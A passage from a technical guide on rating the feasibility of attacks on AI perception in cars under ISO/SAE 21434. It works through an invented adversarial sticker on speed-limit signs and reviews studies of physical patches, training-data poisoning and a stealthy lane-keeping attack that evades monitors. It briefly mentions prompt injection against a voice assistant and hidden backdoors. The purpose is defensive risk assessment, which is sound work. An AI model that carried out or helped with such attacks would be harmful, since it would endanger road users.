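The attack vector is supposed to describe how the attacker reaches the vulnerable component, which here is the camera function. The sticker reaches it through light, from several metres away, much as a radio signal reaches an antenna. "Adjacent" is therefore the closest of the four categories, which gives a medium rating. The sticker would count as "physical", and rate very low, if that category covered access to any object involved in the attack. Under CVSS, changing the vector from physical to adjacent raises the maximum exploitability score from 0.91 to 2.84.

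The first attacker needs physical access to a camera unit while developing the sticker, but the attacker owns that unit. Having to buy one would be an odd reason to rate the attack as nearly infeasible.

"Adjacent" therefore seems the better choice, but neither answer is satisfactory because the categories come from computer security and fit a camera poorly. Breier and Hou exclude sensor spoofing from their own reference scores because they think it needs a separate interpretation of feasibility. None of their five attacker profiles (owner, workshop, unauthorised third party, analyst with a purchased unit, and remote attacker) describes someone who only places an object in view of a car's camera.

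The attack-vector method can also overstate how exploitable a finding is. An instruction hidden in a message to the car's voice assistant arrives over a network, so the method rates it high even if testers needed months to find wording that worked.

Attack potential is the best of the three methods for attacks on AI, because it at least accounts for the attacker's effort. If a carmaker's procedures require the attack-vector method, the report should explain the choice of vector and also give the attack-potential score.

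### The first attacker and the follower

Attack potential raises a different problem because the effort depends on whether the attacker is developing the attack or repeating it with an existing method or object. In the invented example, the first attacker needs several months to design a sticker that makes the sign reader output a higher speed limit, and a follower receives the finished sticker.

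| Factor | First attacker | Follower with the finished sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 1 day: 0 |
| Specialist expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 28 | 1 |
| Attack feasibility | Very low | High |

Knowledge is rated public for both because neither uses internal documents. The window of opportunity is rated easy rather than unlimited because the sticker works only in dry daylight and the attacker needs a moment when nobody is watching.

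Most of the first attacker's score comes from elapsed time, where the scale has a large jump after one month. If the work took up to a month, the total would be 15 and the rating medium. One more day would raise the total to 28 and lower the rating to very low. With the other four scores unchanged, no elapsed time produces a low rating. Testers should therefore record how long the development took and whether they counted calendar days or working days, particularly if the result is close to a month.

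Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in attacks on hardware. One of their examples uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a control unit skip its check of new software. They assumed that the unit had no specific protection, and the attack received every possible rating:

| Attacker | Total | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker with unlimited access | 27 | Very low |
| Follower who owns the car or has bought a unit | 11 | High |
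| Follower in a workshop | 15 | Medium |
| Follower who has to remove and replace the unit unnoticed | 21 | Low |

The control unit is the same in all four rows.

### Why the follower's rating should normally govern

Breier and Hou recommend rating a hardware attack for someone who reproduces it rather than the person who first develops it. Their main reason is that cars can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives methods and tools time to spread. This applies to the sticker too. A carmaker that bases its decision on the first attacker's 28 points is assuming that nobody will publish or sell the design while its cars are in service.

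An example in ISO/SAE 21434 also supports the follower's rating. Where several attack paths lead to the same threat, the example uses the highest feasibility among them. Using a finished sticker is one such path, and its feasibility is high.

The result holds even if the follower doesn't receive a perfect object. A follower who has only the design might need a week (1 point), some skill (3), an easy opportunity (1) and specialised printing equipment (4). This adds up to 9, which still rates as high.

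One reasonable objection is that a follower exists only if someone has already developed the attack and passed it on. Analysts are supposed to rate elapsed time against what experts know at the time of the rating. If only the testers know about the sticker, a literal reading of that rule supports using the first attacker's score. But the carmaker may not learn when others find out about the sticker, and correcting cars already on the road takes time. It makes more sense to plan for the follower and treat secrecy as a temporary advantage.

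A follower may also have to repeat much of the first attacker's work. Breier and Hou make an exception for attacks that have to be redeveloped for each unit, but only if there is evidence that they do. A sticker might work on one sign but fail on another with a different background, or work on the test car but fail on one with a slightly different camera angle. Testers can check this without much effort by giving the sticker and a page of instructions to a colleague who wasn't involved, then repeating some runs with a second sign and a second car. Without such a check, the carmaker shouldn't assume that followers will struggle, just as Breier and Hou give no credit for untested resistance.

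The most serious objection to rating the follower is that almost every finding rates high. All four hardware attacks in Breier and Hou's comparison rate high for a follower with unlimited access, so the rating no longer helps the carmaker decide which to fix first. The first attacker's score still helps with this because it gives a rough idea of how soon followers might appear. A sticker that takes a weekend to develop will probably spread sooner than one that takes six months. The report should therefore contain both scores and use the follower's as the official rating, unless tests show that followers have to develop the attack again.

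### When an easier attack exists

An attacker who wants the car to speed up could also hang a fake sign with a higher speed limit over the real one. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a 2023 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hamon and Junklewitz argue that an elaborate attack is unlikely if a simpler one achieves the same result.

Breier and Hou turn this argument into a test they call dominance. One attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. While the dominating path exists, the other path can't raise the risk, because an attacker has an option that is at least as easy.

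Suppose the fake sign takes a few days to make (1 point), requires no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and has the same easy window of opportunity. It is then no harder than the first attacker's path on any factor and easier on at least one, but it takes longer than the follower's path, which needs less than a day. Once finished stickers are available, an analyst who considers only the first attacker could wrongly dismiss the sticker as a needlessly difficult way to do what a fake sign does.

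The easier attack also has to cause the same damage. A fake sign misleads the driver as well as the car, while a driver might notice the car misreading a sign with a sticker on it. A control may also remove the easier attack. If the carmaker finds a way to detect fake signs that doesn't stop stickers, the sticker becomes the easiest remaining attack and the analysts have to rate it again.

### How smart-card evaluation separates the two efforts

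Laboratories that test smart cards, such as bank cards, have long dealt with attacks that are hard to develop but easy to copy. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance for these evaluations, distinguishes "identification", the effort to demonstrate an attack for the first time, from "exploitation", the effort to use it afterwards, for example with a script published on the internet. According to the guidance, users of smart-card certificates need to know how much effort each requires so that they can manage their own risks.

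This supports recording the first attacker and the follower separately, which ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't do. But it doesn't support letting the follower's score determine the rating. In the Joint Interpretation Library's 2020 version, the evaluator adds the points for the two phases because together they make up the complete attack. If an analyst added the two totals for the sticker, the result would be 29, which the automotive scale would rate as very low feasibility. That rating would hide how little effort the follower needs.

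Smart-card scores can't be copied into a car's threat analysis because the smart-card method has its own point values and bands. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) lists the bands, and a card needs at least 31 points to count as resistant to attackers with high attack potential. "High" therefore describes a strong attacker whom the card can withstand, whereas high feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434 means that an attack is easy. A supplier that works in both industries should state which meaning it intends and which edition of the smart-card method it used, since ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), the EU's version, has replaced one from 2024.

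### Evidence from attacks on AI

The Joint Research Centre's study is the most useful evidence on how much work it takes to physically attack sign recognition. Hamon and Junklewitz, who had expertise in both AI and security but limited time, tried to reproduce a published method for making patches that cause a model to misread signs. They began with digital images and measured how often the patch still worked after simulated changes in viewing conditions.

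| Test | Average success |
|---|---|
| Published result | 77.53% |
| Their reproduction, same set of changes | 75.37% |
| Their reproduction, different set of changes | 54.97% |

They could reproduce the published figure reasonably well, but only after rewriting much of the code and working out settings the paper didn't give. The fall to 54.97% suggests the attack was partly tuned to the conditions its developers had tested. In another experiment, simulating a change of perspective reduced average success from 70% to 23%. Also changing the brightness, colour and patch placement reduced the average to between 7% and 18%.

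They then printed patches and put them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Small changes in the camera's angle or distance could decide whether the attack worked. They concluded that they had not found a stable way to produce robust physical patches, even in the laboratory, and that this would realistically lower a threat assessment.

For the sticker, this evidence supports a high score for the time and expertise the first attacker needs. It is weaker evidence about later attackers who copy the attack. Those who have to print a patch may have the same problems with colours and materials, but those who buy a finished one only have to place it correctly. The study also covers only one method, from before 2024, and the failure of two researchers with limited time doesn't prove that a determined attacker would fail.

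Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort instead of judging it. They attacked a model that recognises German road signs by poisoning half of its training images, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. They reported four results, three for the effort and one for the damage:

- 21 steps, counting everything the attacker had to know or do
- 1,037 seconds for training the model and running the attack
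- 9% of the processor's capacity and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory
- a damage value of 4.62, which combines the changes in accuracy and related measures

They kept the effort values separate because they found no consistent way to convert seconds, hardware use and steps into a common unit. (The damage value needs some caution too. They describe it as the sum of the inverted performance measures, but the four measures in their table add up to only 3.89.)

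Attack potential puts different kinds of difficulty on one scale, which Schröder and Breier avoided doing. Going from one month to six months adds 13 points, while going from a layman to a team of experts adds only 8. These point values are set by convention rather than measured. A carmaker still needs a single rating to make a decision, but a reader who sees only "28" can't tell whether the obstacle is time, skill or access. The report should therefore list all five scores.

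Measured effort can also mislead. The attack by Schröder and Breier took about 17 minutes of computing, but the attacker first needs control over half of the training data, which could be the hardest part when the target is a carmaker's sign reader. The attack-potential table would probably reflect that difficulty under knowledge and opportunity, which computing time doesn't measure.

Mairaj ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, show how a new method can change a rating. In a simulation, they attacked a lane-keeping system by falsifying the car's reported position on its internal network. One version of the attack used confidential design data, while the other used only recordings of normal network traffic. Both pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course and kept it out of its lane for around nine seconds.

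| Factor | With design data | With recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 (low) | 8 (high) |

Removing the need for design data cut the total by 13 points, but only 7 of those came from the knowledge factor. The other 6 reflect the researchers' judgment that the new attack also takes less time and skill. If they had changed only the knowledge score, the total would have been 14 and the rating medium.

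Their reasons for the lower scores are also open to question. They allow up to a week because the attacker doesn't have to discover a vulnerability, and they require only proficiency because the statistical technique is standard. These reasons assume that the attacker already knows the technique works, so they arguably apply only to later attackers and not to the first, who had to think of it. Even so, the study is a good warning against treating secrecy as protection. An analyst who rated this threat as low because it required confidential data would have been wrong as soon as somebody found a way to attack without that data.

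### Criticism of the scoring

People who use attack potential have complained that it gives inconsistent results. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues (2022), writing from a supplier's perspective, said the results often don't reflect reality. They singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts interpret very differently, and proposed modified scales. Breier and Hou also cite Kamtam and colleagues (2025), who found that this factor doesn't separate remote attacks from physical ones and estimate it by simulation instead.

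Analysts could disagree about the sticker's window of opportunity. One might call it unlimited because anybody can walk up to a road sign, while another might call it difficult because the attacker has to fool a particular car in the right light. The disagreement doesn't change either attacker's rating here. The follower's total ranges from 0 to 10, which is always rated high, and the first attacker's ranges from 27 to 37, which is always rated very low. Analysts can run the same check on any finding by replacing each disputed score with its highest and lowest plausible values.

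In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting also expect scores to vary between experts, and don't think a numerical system can solve this. They work for exida, a consultancy that assesses companies against ISO/SAE 21434, so they see many such ratings. But neither they nor Breier and Hou measured how much independent analysts disagree, and Breier and Hou leave this for future work.

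Companies also use different scales under the same name. The elapsed-time scores that Röttgermann and colleagues attribute to the standard give only 4 points for six months, where Breier and Hou give 17. (The scores that Mairaj ud din and Ahmed use agree with Breier and Hou's.) Röttgermann and colleagues also describe HEAVENS, an older automotive method that omits elapsed time. Costantino and colleagues use a simplified scale of 1 to 4 points per factor, with its own bands. Applying each scheme to the two invented attackers gives very different results:

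| Scheme | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, if the sticker counts as physical | Very low | Very low |
| Attack vector, if the sticker counts as adjacent | Medium | Medium |
| Attack potential, scores used here | 28: very low | 1: high |
| Attack potential, with 4 points for six months | 15: medium | 1: high |
| HEAVENS, converted to the standard's ratings | 4: medium | 1: high |
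| Simplified scale of 1 to 4 points | 11: low | 6: medium |

On the simplified scale, the follower rates only medium even though there are almost no obstacles. The lowest possible total is 5, and the high band ends at 5, so an attack rates high only if it gets the minimum score on every factor.

Two suppliers could agree on the facts and still give a carmaker different ratings for the same sticker if they use different scales. The carmaker should specify the scale in its contracts, and the report should include the scale or cite its exact edition.

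### What attack potential leaves out

None of the five factors measures how often the attack works. Breier and Hou let repeatability affect the score through elapsed time, since an attack that rarely works takes longer to carry out. But if a sticker stays on the sign, the attacker can wait for it to work without further effort. A sticker that fools the car in 35% of runs and one that fools it in 5% would both give the follower a score of 1.

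One sticker is more dangerous than the other, but how much more depends on the target. If the attacker wants to harm a particular person who will drive past once, the chances of success are 35% and 5%. If any car of the right type will do, the chance of at least one success grows with every car that passes, by the same formula as when one car has several chances to memorise a fake sign. At a success rate of 35%, five cars give a chance of about 88%. At 5%, it takes 60 cars to reach 95%. These figures are rough, because cars that pass on the same day meet similar light, but a low success rate may still offer little protection on a busy road.

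Attack potential has no term for detection either. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed's table gives high feasibility to both their stealthy attack, which set off each monitor at most 2.4% of the time, and a crude attack that sent random values and set off one monitor 99.9% of the time. They suggest adjusting the risk formula by the share of the attack that the monitors miss. For the sticker, the equivalent would be how often the driver or another function in the car detects the wrong limit.

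The report should give the feasibility rating, the measured success rate and any evidence of detection separately. If ease, reliability and detection were combined in a single number, readers couldn't tell which of them a remedy had changed.

### How ratings age

A feasibility rating can become outdated even if the car doesn't change. Publishing the attack method has the most abrupt effect, because other attackers can then copy it instead of working it out themselves. Equipment also gets cheaper. Breier and Hou note that attackers can now disturb a chip's power supply with tools costing tens of dollars, and produce electromagnetic pulses with tools costing a few hundred. Equipment that counts as specialised today may be standard long before the car is scrapped.

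AI tools may also reduce the time and expertise that an attack requires. Hamon and Junklewitz spent a significant part of their project writing code and repairing published code, which a coding assistant could plausibly speed up. If such tools cut the first attacker's time to under a month and let a proficient person do an expert's work, the total would fall from 28 to 12, and the rating would rise from very low to high. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, gives evidence about attacks on computer networks. It doesn't establish that AI can design a sticker that works on a real road, where printing, placement and light cause much of the difficulty. Analysts should therefore ask how long the development would take with current tools rather than lower the scores automatically.

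The scoring tables can change too. Attack potential comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating IT products. Its new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 edition in May. A carmaker doesn't have to recalculate old ratings for each new edition, but it needs to know which tables the ratings came from.

Every rating should therefore have a date and a list of events that would prompt a reassessment. For the sign reader, these would include a published attack on the same camera family, ready-made attack stickers on sale, a new software version, and evidence that the attack takes less time or skill than the analysts assumed. An annual review would catch slower changes, such as falling equipment prices.

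### A template for the rating

The template gives the reason for every score, so that a later reader can see which assumptions have changed. The entries are invented.

| Item | First attacker | Follower | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 0 | Development took the testers more than one month but less than six; placing the sticker takes minutes |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 0 | Development required experience with attacks on image models; placing the sticker requires none |
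| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 | The testers used only public information and a purchased unit |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | Anyone can reach the sign, but only in dry daylight and when nobody is watching |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | Test bench for the camera unit; none for the follower |
| Total and feasibility | 28: very low | 1: high | Attack-potential scores from ISO/SAE 21434:2021, Annex G |

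The rest of the template explains how to use the scores:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Official rating | High, based on the follower |
| Reason for this choice | No evidence that a follower would have to develop the sticker again |
| Success rate | 21 of 60 runs (35%); 19% to 56% after allowing for similar runs within sessions |
| Detection | Version 4.2.0 has no check against the map; the testers did not measure whether ordinary drivers notice |
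| Easier attacks with the same result | Fake sign; easier than developing a sticker, but not easier than using a finished one |
| Disputed scores | Window of opportunity; any value from 0 to 10 gives the same ratings |
| System under test | Software 4.2.0, with the model included in that version |
| Analysts and date | Two named analysts who scored separately; 1 October 2026 |
| Events that reopen the rating | Published attack on this camera family; stickers on sale; new software version; evidence of lower effort |
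| Next review | 1 October 2027 at the latest |

The analysts should score the finding separately before they compare scores. If they disagree, the report should give both sets and explain how they settled the difference.

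## Stating what the tests do not show

A successful attack proves that the tested system has a weakness under the recorded conditions, but a failed search doesn't prove that the system has none. In the invented example, the sticker fooled the sign reader in 21 of 60 runs, which proves that such a sticker exists. If every sticker the testers tried had failed, an attacker with more time or a better idea might still have found one that works.

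If one sticker design in 500 fools the sign reader, testers who try 40 designs at random have about a 92% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who tries 2,000 has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. Real testers don't choose designs at random, so they should do better, but they rarely know by how much.

A search can also fail because the attack method is unsuitable. Many attacks use the model's gradient to work out how to change an image so that the model moves closer to a wrong answer. Talluri describes how some defences make the gradient misleading without removing the wrong answers, so the attack fails even though a slightly different image would have fooled the model. Even the standard set of attacks used in the re-tests of more than 50 models can miss successful attacks. Guo and colleagues, whom Talluri cites, built an attack that outperformed that set on 16 of 20 defended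 models.

*Off the Rails* (2026), a study of end-to-end driving planners, shows how to interpret a weak attack result. Adversarial patches barely affected one planner, whose collision rate stayed at or below 3.7%. But it performed much worse when the researchers changed the pixels directly. They attributed the low collision rate to the difficulty of designing one patch for many scenes, not to general robustness.

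After a failed search, the report should therefore state that the testers found no working attack, and give the effort and conditions, but not state that no attack exists. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of printed patterns meant to fool cameras that look down from the air, is similarly careful in comparing simulated and physical results. Its simulated success rate was 12.1%, and its physical trials showed only that the real rate was probably below 13.3%. It concludes that the physical sample was "too small to resolve" a difference between simulation and reality, and does not claim that there is none.

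### The limitations to state

A test report should include the cause of each limitation and the likely direction of the resulting error, because a reader who knows only that the result is "subject to limitations" can't tell whether the danger is greater or smaller than reported.

When the agreed scope leaves out attackers or classes of attack, the system usually looks safer than it is, because withstanding one attack is poor evidence of withstanding others. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues tested 16 image models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Judged by the attack that hurt each model most, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved.

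Limited time and computing effort also make the system look safer. The error grows as tools improve and others publish attacks.

Test results can overstate or understate the danger in untested conditions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports tests of 30 types of patch under five levels of light, in which the attacks weakened as the light got brighter. If stickers on signs behave the same way, tests in bright daylight understate the danger at dusk. The researchers photographed their patches with a phone from at most nine metres away, so their results justify testing at dusk but don't reliably predict what those tests would find.

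Testers may use a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real one, because they or the imagined attacker can't get the real one. An attack's success rate can differ greatly between the two. In simulations for *SwitchPatch* (2025), patches designed to attack one image model succeeded 70.9% of the time on that model, but between 10.7% and 36.5% of the time on four others. A success rate measured on the surrogate therefore probably overstates the danger to the real system. If testers design patches on a surrogate and then try them on the real system, the result probably understates the danger, because an attacker with access to the real model could design better patches.

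Tests run with fallback functions switched off, perhaps to study the camera function on its own, tend to overstate the danger, because downstream software or the driver might catch a wrong reading. But the carmaker can't assume that a fallback would have stopped the attack, because nobody tested that.

When the supplier doesn't let testers inspect something, such as the training data, the system usually looks safer than it is, because a backdoor may have no visible effect in ordinary runs. Untested versions and variants could be more or less safe than the tested one, since retraining may remove a weakness or introduce one.

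A later event can make an untested matter important, and new evidence can make a stated limitation out of date. Breier and Hou name three events that reopen a decision about hardware: a change in the architecture or the assumed attackers, a new key or security decision that needs protection, and a published attack on the same family of components. The table applies these ideas to the sign reader, using invented wording.

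| Limitation | Sample sentence | Bites when | Expires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and attack classes not tried | "The testers tried only altered signs. They have no evidence about poisoned training data." | Someone gains access to the training data | Testers try that class of attack |
| Limited time and computing effort | "The testers stopped when the agreed working time ran out. A longer search might find a sticker that works more often." | Someone publishes an attack on this camera family, or new tools reduce the effort | Never completely; a longer search reduces it |
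| Conditions outside those tested | "All runs took place in dry daylight at 30 to 80 km/h. The sticker may work more or less often at night, in rain or at other speeds." | Someone publishes an attack that works in other conditions | Testers repeat the runs in those conditions |
| Simulation or bench result not confirmed on a vehicle | "The testers saw this result only on the bench and have not confirmed it in a moving car." | A manager relies on the result to release the software | Testers complete matching runs on the track |
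| Surrogate model | "The testers designed these stickers on a substitute model. Stickers designed on the real one may work better." | The real model leaks, or an attacker extracts a closer copy | Testers repeat the search on the real model |
| Fallback functions switched off | "The driver let the car follow the false limit, so the success rate does not allow for drivers who notice it." | The carmaker cites the fallback as protection | Testers repeat the runs with the fallback active |
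| Supplier parts not inspected | "The supplier did not provide the training data, so the testers could not check it for poisoned images." | The supplier reports a breach or changes its data source | The supplier provides access or results that the carmaker can review |
| Versions and variants not tested | "The results apply to software 4.2.0 in the EU variant, tested on one car." | The carmaker releases an update or sells the function in another market | Testers attack the new version or variant |

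Some of these limitations may already matter when the testers write the report. For example, excluding night driving leaves out a known attack that uses reflective patches that work under headlights.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

A simulation can miss a failure that happens in reality, which gives false confidence, or report one that doesn't, which is a false alarm. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. They warn that including real-world content in a simulation, such as recorded traffic, doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical tests produce the same verdict.

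False confidence is the more dangerous error for an adversarial test, and it can be common. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) searched for small patches of image noise that would make a camera-guided robot leave its track. They tested 60 of these disturbances twice in simulation and once on the real robot, then compared each simulated run with the real one.

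| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

The simulation's predictions of failure were right in 58 of 61 comparisons (95%), but its predictions of safety were wrong in 28 of 59 (47%). These percentages wouldn't apply exactly to a car, because the robot was a small rover, the real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, and the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of simulated failures and successes. The experiment still supports using simulation to find attacks worth trying on a vehicle, but not to rule attacks out.

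The European Union's type-approval law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), already has a procedure for checking simulations. It defines virtual testing as computer simulation that demonstrates compliance without a physical vehicle or part. It requires a physical test, a comparison of the results with those of the mathematical model, and proof that they are comparable. The approval authority receives a validation report and must be told of any change to the model or software that is likely to invalidate the report. It can then require a new validation.

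The procedure is a good model for adversarial testing, although the rules were written for simpler tests. *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods* (2022), the UK's version of the relevant annex, begins its list of permitted uses with items such as the dimensions of steps and handholds and the strength of door latches. A latch's strength is much easier to calculate than a camera's response to a sticker. In November 2025, France proposed a guideline on virtual testing for the UN's resolution R.E.3, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as under informal review.

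In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared photographs of physical attacks on perception with simulated versions, the kind of comparison a test report needs. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including a speed-limit sign, and photographed each from about 300 positions. They recreated the same views both by building the patch into a 3D reconstruction of the scene and by pasting a flat, distorted image of the patch onto the picture. The table gives the attack's success rate for some of the views.

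| Distance and viewing angle | Real printed patch | 3D reconstruction | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All views | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| 3 m or more, 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

Across all views, the reconstruction's estimate of the attack's success was within one percentage point of the real result. From three metres or more, however, the reconstruction overstated the attack's success by about 15 to 17 points, while the overlay understated it by about 11 to 12. A car reads signs from more than three metres away, so the overall figure would be the wrong one to quote for the sign reader. Yuan and Zhang limited their later experiments to shorter distances, where the match was better.

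Printing also causes errors. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches reduced object detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed versions reduced it only to 0.90. The evidence for simulation is more favourable with lidar. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) concludes that simulation can effectively replace physical tests of whether attacks with physical objects are feasible. This may be because lidar depends more on an object's shape than on its printed colours.

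Industry practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulation adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Before relying on a simulated success rate for the sign reader, testers should try the same stickers on the track at matching distances, angles and light levels. They should compare whether the car accepted the false limit in simulation and on the track, and report the results for each distance instead of one average. The track runs must include some stickers that failed to fool the car in simulation, or the comparison can't show whether the simulation missed attacks that work on the real car.

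### What robustness guarantees cover

Mathematical guarantees seem to avoid the problem of failed searches because they cover every input within a defined range. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural network robustness. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview, and part 2, a 2023 standard, covers formal methods, which prove a property mathematically. ISO/IEC have also been working on a third part about statistical methods. Anyone citing it should check its status first.

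A typical formal guarantee concerns one image $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much each pixel value may change:

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every change }\delta\text{ with }\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Talluri gives 8/255 as the standard limit in a widely used image test, which lets each colour value change by about 3% of its full range. A black sticker on a white sign changes some values by nearly 100%, so a proof that the model's answer stays the same within that limit doesn't apply to the sticker. The proof also covers only the images that the engineers checked, and only the model, not the lens or the cruise control. The software that calculates such proofs can also contain mistakes. Talluri cites work in which He and colleagues found bugs in three established verification tools.

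Statistical guarantees have a similar problem. In randomised smoothing, a method from Cohen and colleagues, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image and chooses the most common answer. If one answer wins with probability of at least $p$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no alteration smaller than $R$ can change the result:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the limit $R$ is about 0.58 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A sticker that covers 200 pixels and changes each of their three colour values by 0.5 has a size of about 12.2, which is about 21 times the limit. The guarantee depends on an estimate of $p$, and it applies only if the car uses the noisy copies when it reads a sign.

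Such guarantees are still useful against sensor noise or an attacker who makes tiny digital changes to images. A useful guarantee for road signs would have to cover every sticker up to a given size, in every position, as the distance, angle and light change. A report that cites a guarantee should therefore state which changes, which images and which part of the system the guarantee covers.

### Argued, documented and demonstrated resistance

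A low attack feasibility rating is partly a claim that the component resists attack. Breier and Hou distinguish three ways to support this claim for hardware:

- Argued: the analysts record their reasoning and the assumptions behind it.
- Documented: the supplier or a third party provides a summary of an evaluation that covers the specific function and configuration.
- Demonstrated: the carmaker's analysts can review test results for hardware and software representative of production.

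A description of a defence does not count as documented or demonstrated resistance, because it shows that the defence exists but not how well it works.

The required support depends on how severe the harm is and how far an attack's effects extend. For major or severe harm, Breier and Hou require documented resistance if the attack affects only one unit. They require demonstrated resistance if the result extends to other units, if it defeats a control that others depend on, or if someone has published a comparable attack. An argument is enough if the harm is negligible or the attacker can't reach the component.

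Until the required evidence exists, analysts rate the component as if it had no specific protection. In one of Breier and Hou's examples, a security chip stores keys whose loss could cause severe harm. Without a suitable evaluation summary from the supplier, the feasibility rating for an attack on the chip rises from very low to high, and the risk value from 2 to 5.

The no-credit rule suits AI components well because nobody can judge a model's resistance by reading its design. In the study of patch defences with different light levels, a defence called PAD did well on digital images, but many others surpassed it in physical tests because it tended to mistake people for patches. So a map check, for example, should not lower the sign reader's feasibility rating until testers have attacked the function with the check switched on.

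The three levels need more adaptation. Breier and Hou took their default scores from published attacks on hardware, so a carmaker would need its own defaults for AI. The follower's scores for a finished sticker are a reasonable starting point. The carmaker would also have to decide how far an attack's effects extend. One altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, but the same design may work on every car that uses the same AI model. Demonstrated resistance therefore seems the right requirement for a function that could cause severe harm.

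Demonstration is also weaker evidence for AI than for hardware. Laboratories that measure information leaking from a chip can follow an established standard, but Talluri describes five incompatible approaches to evaluating adversarial robustness. Retraining can make a result out of date. For an AI component, "demonstrated" should therefore mean that the testers designed attacks against the specific defence and ran them on the model version that customers will receive.

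One objection is that this would require expensive tests of almost every AI function. Breier and Hou examined only published attacks that had succeeded, so they can't rule out that their method requires too much. But an argument would still be enough, without a test, for functions that can do little harm, such as an assistant that only explains warning lights.

### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose the supplier's draft summary contains the sentence "The function is robust to manipulated signs." It doesn't identify the software version or the conditions, and it covers every possible manipulation. It is also false, because one sticker worked in 21 of 60 runs. The evidence in the invented example would support this instead:

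> One adversarial sticker made software 4.2.0 accept a higher speed limit in 21 of 60 runs, compared with 1 of 60 for a plain sticker. All runs were in dry daylight on a closed track, at 30 to 80 km/h. Within the agreed working time, the testers found no other sticker that met the success criterion. They did not test at night, in rain or on other software versions.

If no sticker had worked, the first two sentences would become "In the agreed working time, the testers found no sticker that made software 4.2.0 accept a higher speed limit", followed by the conditions and the number of designs tried. Calling the software "robust" would still be too strong. The limitations should stay in the same paragraph as the result, because the manager who decides on the release may read only the summary.

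## Choosing and recording the remedy

The urgency of a remedy depends on the finding's risk value, which combines attack feasibility and impact on a scale from 1 to 5. The altered speed-limit sign has a risk value of 4 using the follower's feasibility score and 1 using the first attacker's.

### The impact rating

The impact rating estimates how badly the damage scenario would harm road users. Analysts rate four kinds of harm separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe:

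- safety: injuries
- financial: losses such as a speeding fine
- operational: a vehicle function that no longer works properly
- privacy: exposure of personal data

Breier and Hou point out that the standard also lets an organisation add categories for its own assets. Model theft, which mainly harms the manufacturer, would then have its own impact rating.

The safety levels follow ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. "Major" means serious injuries that the victim will probably survive, and "severe" means injuries that the victim may not survive. In the invented example, the analysts rate the safety impact of the altered sign as major.

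Someone could reasonably argue for a severe rating, because a speeding car can kill a pedestrian. *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems* (Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami, 2024) explains that ISO 26262 treats people's ability to avoid harm as a separate factor from its severity, so the analysts should not reply that the driver would brake in time. The report should give the reason for the rating and show what would change if it were one level higher.

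A small difference can decide the rating. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed rated a lane departure in their lane-keeping simulation as major if it lasted less than one second and severe if it lasted longer. One of their attacks kept the car out of its lane for 1.02 seconds, so they rated it severe.

### The matrix and the formula

ISO/SAE 21434 offers an example matrix for finding the risk value, and also an example formula:

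$$R = 1 + I \times F$$

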